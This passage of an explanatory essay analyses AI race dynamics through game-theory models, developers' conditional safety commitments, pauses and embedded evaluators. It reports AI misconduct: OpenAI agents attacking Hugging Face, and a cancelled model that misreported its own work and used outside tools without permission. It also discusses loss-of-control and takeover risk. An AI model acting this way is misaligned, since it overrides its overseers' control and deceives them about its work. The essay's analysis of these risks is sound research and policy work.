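- Above 78%, players choose safety on their own, so regulation changes little.

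When the prize is far away, the steady gains along the way matter more and safe play spreads more easily. In some of these cases, society would gain if players took more risks.

The general pattern is convincing, in that rules are most useful when a danger is large enough to matter to everyone but too small to deter each competitor. The 33% figure is much less useful for AI catastrophes, because the worst outcome in the basic model is that a player loses what it has won. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when other players share the setback, but even a shared setback is less severe than extinction. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to get powerful AI 1.5 times as fast. If a catastrophe is much worse than winning nothing, regulation starts to help at a much lower risk.

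### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play a version of this race. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 finished. The average age was 28, and 44% came from South Africa.

Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. Each got 1 point for the round if both played safe and 2 points if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were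 level.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the winner's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, both groups played unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. A group with a 10% maximum, added later, played unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

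Some unsafe play made sense even in the 90% group. A single unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always played safe, and it added only about 10 percentage points of risk. The 56% still looks reckless there, because two players who always played unsafe would average about 7 points each over nine rounds, the average length they should have expected. Two who always played safe would get 59 each.

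The strongest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafe after an opponent did. Their odds of doing so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would do so about 65% to 70% of the time after an opponent's unsafe move.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe move, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to do it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after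 their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

The experiment supports the idea that people take more risks when their rivals do, which may well be true of executives too. But it is little guide to how strongly a company would react, because the players were anonymous, had at most a few pounds at stake, and could not talk or make agreements. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act without one. If companies do react this way, it could also help a slowdown, because players who copy an opponent's unsafe moves also copy safe ones.

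### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two assumptions that make winning a race to superintelligence attractive also make racing extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Granting both, Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers that a country would have to get past to win.

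The first is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it was finished. It would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it might win the race itself. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no need to race. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because it would need enormous data centres. And if China thought it could win, the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

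The second is loss of control. If an AI system could defeat every army in the world, its makers could not survive losing control of it. A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve so suddenly that nobody else can keep up, which would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it.

The third is that a country might win the race and still lose its democracy. The few people in charge of the AI system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a race would let them build it quickly and in secret.

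*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs one step at a time. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

| Argument | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing increases many catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
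| Cooperation has further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and the last is a stag hunt. The danger of racing doesn't affect the choice in the second row because the paper subtracts it only when both sides race. In the payoffs at the start of this section, a lone racer also risks a catastrophe, so danger alone is enough to change the game. Counting that risk would therefore strengthen the paper's argument.

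The paper's reasons for each step are more persuasive than its numbers. It lists five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, including a preventive war and the misuse of obedient AI, and points out that solving alignment would directly remove only one of them. Much safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, and the answer is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. A slight lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, especially one that can steal the leading model.

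One reply is that the two parts of this case are in tension, because racing is most dangerous if superintelligence brings total domination and least rewarding if it doesn't. Between these extremes, a lead could be valuable without being decisive. For example, an advantage in hacking or weapons design might be well worth having, yet too small for China to start a war over. Katzke and Futerman show that a race for total domination would be foolish, but their argument is much weaker against a race for this kind of limited lead, which is all that many people in Washington want.

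Another reply is that a rational government might race even if it accepted the danger. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it will build its own. But it would decide not to if an agreement reduced China's chance of building one to below 10%.

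Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Governments' behaviour gives this view some support. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, although great uncertainty would normally be a reason to wait. Tan explains this as a game of pre-emption, in which each country moves early because it fears the other will. But mutual racing is also a stable outcome of a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best if they cooperate, so a race in progress doesn't show that an agreement would fail.

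It is also unclear what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on this, though in its final table racing still has the higher payoff in that case (1 against 0). It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so. That is plausible, since people race partly out of fear, but there is little direct evidence of how Beijing would respond.

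A government deciding whether to hold back would therefore have to judge how likely its rival was to do the same. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would not need to be certain, so checks on compliance could be far from perfect. This is true of any stag hunt, but how confident the government must be depends heavily on the payoffs. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. The threshold is 33% with the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* and 50% in the stag hunt at the start of this section. All these payoffs are invented, and if the true ones are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, Washington and Beijing would each need to be almost sure that the other would hold back.

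## How much speed comes from competition between companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up American AI companies. A game with two choices can show why rivals race, but not how much faster they go as a result. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three identical companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

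These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Lifland and colleagues chose the main inputs in August 2026 "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Their example has three companies, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. That chance falls to about 40% if the government caps the risk each company may take. The model is mainly useful for showing how the companies' incentives work and which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

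### What a month of delay is worth

Each company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In a race, 50% goes to capability research and 5% to safety. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does, and quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of that research.

*Hazard* is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, or about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Gan distinguishes two kinds. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability, and it builds up every month. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how much capability the company gains. A company that pauses avoids step hazard but still faces state hazard from the models it already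 has.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which reduces all later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36).

Delay therefore lets the company reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also lengthens the company's exposure to the danger at each level. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. At the racing pace, the extra knowledge removes about 10.8% and the extra exposure adds about 2.6%, for a value of 8.3% after rounding. The first month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

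Each extra month of delay is worth less than the last because less danger remains to remove. Companies keep slowing down until another month is only just worthwhile to them.

### Three thresholds for waiting another month

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on who decides and what they stand to lose. Suppose that if the takeoff ends without a catastrophe, each of three companies is worth 1 and the commercial leader gains another 3. If each company is equally likely to lead, each expects 2. The companies also prefer money sooner, so each month of waiting lowers the value of what they expect by 0.25%.

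1. Under a common rule, all three companies wait together. One of them still wins the prize, so the only cost is 0.25%. They get the whole reduction in hazard, so they accept another month if it is worth at least **0.25%**.
2. Now suppose each company sets its own pace, but a lottery decides who gets the prize. A company that waits alone reduces the industry's hazard by only a third of the value of a month. All three companies benefit from this reduction, but the one that waits counts only its own benefit. A third of the value must cover the 0.25% cost, so the threshold is **0.75%**.
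3. In a race, arriving early also improves a company's chance of the prize. If the three are level, waiting a month lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3, the company loses 0.05, which is 2.5% of the 2 it expected. The total cost is 2.75%, and a third of the value of a month must cover it, so the threshold is about **8.3%**.

A racing company bears the whole loss from its own delay but counts only a third of the benefit. Its threshold is 33 times as high as the threshold under the common rule, so the two lead to very different speeds.

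| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is close to a pause. The companies finish only because their compute keeps doubling. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times their starting compute, so even 0.06% of that compute would be more than three times what a racing company first used for research. It is hard to believe investors would keep paying for that growth while the models barely improved.

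The model also includes no Chinese competitor. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The last row is therefore a better guide to what an American rule could achieve without China, and the risk there is still almost half.

### How much of the speed is due to the contest

Racing companies move faster than the common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the competition first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if each company must first count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and competition explains only the remaining 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs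 three times as much benefit from delay to give up the same chance of the prize.

Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the difference to the contest. In a second version, where racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

These percentages depend on Gan's assumption that racing companies use half their compute for capability research. Gan chose how much a head start helps in the model to produce that result, rather than observing it in the AI market. With the value Gan chose, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

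The exercise shows that impatience and indifference to rivals' losses cannot explain the race on their own if a month of delay is worth 8.3%. But companies might also race because they think the danger is much smaller. If the risk at full speed were 10%, a month would be worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% a company requires even without a contest. Companies would then use at least half their compute for research whether or not there was a prize to compete for. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. An executive who believes such a figure may be racing mainly because the danger seems acceptable. At a 10% risk, a common rule would still slow the companies down, since 0.63% is above 0.25%.

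### Which results fail under other inputs

The racing result holds only within certain limits. Past any one of the limits below, the three companies don't settle on using half their compute for research, however strong the competition between them.

| Input | Baseline | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | At least about 13 months |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | At least about 12% |
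| Risk after a year's pause at the start | 40% | At most about 49% |
| Share of the danger that comes from having models | 50% | At most about 79% |

A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month of exposure adds more risk. If the takeoff lasts nine months, a company whose rivals use half their compute for research does better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, all three companies still race, putting 95% of their compute into research and finishing in seven months, with a 77% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would still take 63 months, and the risk would fall to about 10%.

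The 40% figure deserves the most suspicion, because it determines how much companies learn by waiting. Lifland and colleagues gave it as the possible effect of a government cap on risk, and Gan assumes that a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would have the same effect. If safety research were three-quarters as productive, companies would race at maximum speed, and the risk would be 89%. The case for the common rule depends on companies learning something useful in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the rule would not slow them down.

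The contest matters across a wider range of inputs. When Gan varies one input at a time, removing the contest first closes 69% to 96% of the difference in risk. These figures exclude cases where the risk is so low that companies would race even without a contest.

### One cautious company, or one more competitor

Suppose one company adopts the common rule's pace by itself and its two rivals respond as they like. The rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same pace would achieve if it bound all three companies. Most of it comes from the cautious company adding less danger itself, since by the model's formulas the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals didn't respond at all. The cautious company would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would fall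 from one in three to roughly one in eighty.

The rivals respond so little because two effects nearly cancel. Each rival now has about an even chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But the contest is also closer, so a month's head start changes the odds more. Their threshold for waiting therefore falls only from 8.3% to about 7.5%. If the prize were smaller relative to what every surviving company keeps, a little restraint by one company would make the others speed up.

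Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one company's caution can slow the others. In their model, competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). Competitors also slow down in Gan's baseline, but the response could be small. A real company would also have to convince its rivals that it would not speed up again later.

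More competitors make the race more dangerous in both models. In Gan's, the racing threshold rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each company counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to win the prize from. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that a new company adds to the industry's total danger only by changing how fast the others go. If each company brings its own danger, individual companies may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

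Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead start with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they spend more of it on speed. Above a critical market size, they race even when they expect a loss. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it might as well stay in and try to win.

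Giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms can do more safety work. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms, unless it applied only to capability research.

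### If companies published everything

In Gan's model, requiring companies to immediately publish all their findings on how to make models more capable slows them to the pace of the common rule, though one might expect it to speed them up.

No company can then get ahead, because its rivals learn of each discovery as soon as it does. Its research brings all three companies' arrival dates forward equally and adds to the danger of all three. If it does enough research to save everyone a month, it gains 0.25% from finishing sooner and bears all the added hazard. This is the same comparison as under the common rule, so the threshold is also 0.25%. If the contest were removed but companies kept their findings private, the threshold would be 0.75%.

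The result is compatible with the precipice model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams take more risks when they can see one another's capabilities. Teams in that model can see a rival's lead but cannot copy the work behind it, whereas full publication lets everyone copy the work, so no team has a lead to protect.

This result would be hard to get in practice. Any delay before publication, or any finding kept secret, would give a company a head start. The model also leaves out the possibility that Chinese companies could use what American companies published. Lifland and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which companies would have to reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish most of the code and all the results from it. A company that used that compute to improve its models' capabilities would supply all the compute but share the benefit with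 its competitors.

### Audits without a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race, because a company gains as much from arriving early as it did before.

Audits could still make the race less dangerous if they led to more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing companies would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, because greater safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous. The risk would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, companies would speed up and the risk would fall to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at an unchanged pace.

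The improvement from 75% to 54% is still large, and is three-quarters of what the common rule achieves when it can delay AI by at most a year. But Gan assumes that every company uses five times as much of its compute for safety, and audits alone might not make companies do that.

The model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up in response. If they used 75% of their compute for capability research and 25% for safety, they would have none left for customers. Customer revenue doesn't count in the model, but real companies need it to pay for chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a single company that takes its extra safety compute from the share that serves customers, mostly early in the takeoff. In that case, the risk falls from 75% to 51%.

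### When companies can respond to each other

The companies in Gan's model each choose one pace and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would therefore fail. At the pace that rule sets, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below what a racing company requires. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time in response to each other, and finds that they can sometimes restrain one another without a government.

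In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a company can develop AI. There is no danger as long as the leading company stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to a company's profit growth, while a rival's racing takes away 12. If both race, each gains only 8 points. When the danger of going beyond the safe level is a constant rate per year, there are three possibilities:

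- Below 8%, both companies prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing, so pacing cannot last.
- Between 8% and 20%, both prefer mutual pacing, but each will race if it expects the other always to race. Either outcome can last.
- Above 20%, a company gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so an endless mutual race cannot last. Pacing can.

The middle range is a stag hunt that continues over time. Each company keeps to the safe pace because speeding up would start a permanent race. Faster safety research makes this cooperation easier to sustain because it raises the safe pace. That is more encouraging than Gan's model, in which companies offset part of any gain in safety by racing harder.

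The companies have to start before their models are too far beyond what safety research can handle. Otherwise the leader would rather keep racing than wait a long time for safety research to catch up, because it would lose growth while waiting and its existing models would still be dangerous.

They also need to see each other's progress, which is difficult when companies keep their most capable models internal. Suppose a company can see only what its rival has released, and releases come six months after development. If safety research advances at half of full speed, the rival could gain a three-month lead before anyone noticed. It would then keep the lead, because the other company could not go faster than full speed. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten it by tracking progress inside the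 companies.

However, faster information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a company that stops can never start again. Both companies may race until disaster strikes if news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational. But when trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can make a company less willing to stop first, because it loses less by waiting for its rival to stop. Stopping together becomes stable again only when the news is fast enough.

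Both papers consider only two companies, which makes a breach easier to trace and respond to than it would be among the four or five leading American developers. Lifland and colleagues think trusted risk assessments could help companies slow down step by step, but they warn that any one company could still send the rest back to racing.

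## Slowing down alone, and promises that depend on rivals

A company can promise to stop if its models become too dangerous, whatever anyone else does. It can also promise to stop only if its rivals are careful too, or to hold back only until a rival catches up or behaves worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have between them made all three kinds of promise, and both have moved away from the unconditional kind.

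### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as an unconditional promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In 2024 it restated the commitment as a promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". A footnote added that year let it lower the safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without them, but the general rule was still to pause.

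Anthropic dropped the rule on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors:

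- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

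These promises cover a clear lead and a field of careful rivals, but not a close race with a careless competitor, when slowing down is hardest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

This gap already matters. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, which it ties to the term "highly capable". So it would now have to use its lead for safety if it had clear evidence that nobody was close behind. But OpenAI keeps its strongest models private, so Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence, and the promise probably doesn't bind it at present.

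Anthropic says it made the change because, if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. Semafor reports that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already sells a model that helps criminals break into computers, a second such model may add little danger. But a company that loses control of its own system creates a new danger, however reckless its rivals are. That is why, in Gan's model, one company's restraint lowered the risk considerably even though its rivals kept racing.

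In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If companies kept such promises, the leading project would have no competitors in the final stage. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and two companies that each think the other careless could both keep this promise and still race to the end.

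In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework but did not mention this clause.

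The conditions are sensible, but they give the least protection when a rival is being reckless. The more dangerous the rival's release, the less another release adds to the overall risk, and the easier it is to be more careful than the rival.

Promises to match careful rivals have a different weakness. If Anthropic will delay once OpenAI is careful, and OpenAI will delay once Anthropic is, both can keep their word without delaying, so one of them has to go first.

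### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI slowed down first, in the summer of 2026, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let projects resume as it secured them. On August 7 it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability.

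In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. It had also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

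These measures were expensive, but they did not delay OpenAI for long. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after the announcement, and within a week it revealed that it had a stronger model.

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

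Leading developers rarely give up a finished model over safety. But a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold it too. The cancellation did not slow research, since OpenAI turned to later models that it expected to be more capable. Cancelling a release also cannot prevent harm during internal testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

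Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue at full speed. By early September, Anthropic had paused some training too. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw both pauses as a direct result of the employees' July letter, which both companies had endorsed within hours, but the incidents themselves are at least as likely a cause.

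On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

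Anthropic had already held back other models, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were not good enough. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Limiting internal use reduces the risk of losing control more than delaying a release does, because a model can influence its successors when the company uses it for its own research.

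If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, a full stop of six weeks would set it back by about three months of progress at the old pace. The real setback should be smaller, because the company delayed one training run and not all its research. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, but rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking were also circulating, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. Still, they do not seem to have thought Anthropic would lose its place in the race over six weeks.

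Companies usually overstate the claim that none of them can slow down alone. A company can delay by weeks on its own, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. None has tried to slow down by the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that slows down alone also has to convince others that it has. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with almost as much access as employees. Their job is to check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic set out its terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase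 of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, plus others | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like for METR, less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports, and more limited rights to publish for the others | Each publishes independently |
| What the company can withhold | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

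METR has already used its freedom to publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's August risk report understated how fast it was moving. But Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that it could speed up rivals, and the same reasoning will probably apply to later findings about acceleration. If so, the public will have to rely on METR's judgement when the stakes are highest.

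The arrangement could also make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic will match careful competitors only if it has "strong evidence" that they are careful. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could publish a judgement on whether each was meeting a given standard without revealing either company's secrets. However, an evaluator can only report that a company is going too fast, and the company still decides whether to slow down.

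### Does a careful leader pull the others along?

Anthropic answers the charge that it is racing with a theory that Amodei calls the "race to the top". He describes three ways a careful company can improve its rivals. It can publish safety techniques that others adopt. It can use responsible practices to attract talented people, so that rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. And it can publish detailed analyses of risk, which help society oversee the whole industry.

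His most detailed example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the media.

Amodei admits a tension in the theory, since leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards both better practices and superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still get others to improve their practices.

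The theory's best evidence is the spread of safety policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to frameworks of this kind. Laws matter more than imitation because they also bind companies that don't want to be careful. OpenAI also announced agreements on embedded evaluators about two months after Amodei's commitment to them. This timing fits the theory but can't prove it, because the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI its own reasons to invite outsiders in.

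After more than two years, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, citing competition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a safety researcher at a leading company predicted something like this in February 2024. The researcher said voluntary governance would work only until companies got close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would take over.

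The August pauses don't fit the theory neatly either. If either company prompted the other to pause that month, it was OpenAI, which paused because of an accident.

Most of the practices that have spread so far are ones a company can adopt without falling far behind its rivals. Writing a safety policy takes some staff time, and giving an evaluator workspace and access takes little effort. A company that slows down loses market share, and it may also lose recruits who admire its caution but prefer to work on the best model. The race to the top is therefore unlikely to produce a long slowdown by itself. Amodei seems to accept this, because he now wants legislation to set the pace.

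### Whether careful people should work there

Amodei argues that Anthropic's existence makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. He believes that others would build powerful AI even if Anthropic didn't, and that a careful company at the frontier can study the most advanced models, show that precautions are affordable, and be heard when governments write rules.

This could be true, but only if the company's good influence outweighs the competition it adds. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. A third company that joined for the sake of safety would have to lower that chance by 22 percentage points through its example, research and lobbying to offset the risk it added. The model leaves out all of those benefits, and its numbers describe a hypothetical scenario, but it gives an idea of how much good influence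 the company may need to have.

Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and nearly every company believes this about itself. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Each new company was meant to make AI safer, but it also gave the others another competitor to fear.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over this in September. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", in posts quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some argue it has pushed the industry closer to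 recursive self-improvement.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two people with similar beliefs about the risk can evidently make opposite choices because they disagree about what difference their staying would make.

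One way to tell whether a company's reason for staying in the race is an excuse is to ask what would make it stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise does not depend on rivals, but it has no threshold and no outside judge. Hubinger's admission shows that a company could keep going without breaking such a promise, since it can lack a plan for the hardest problem and still believe it will find one in time.

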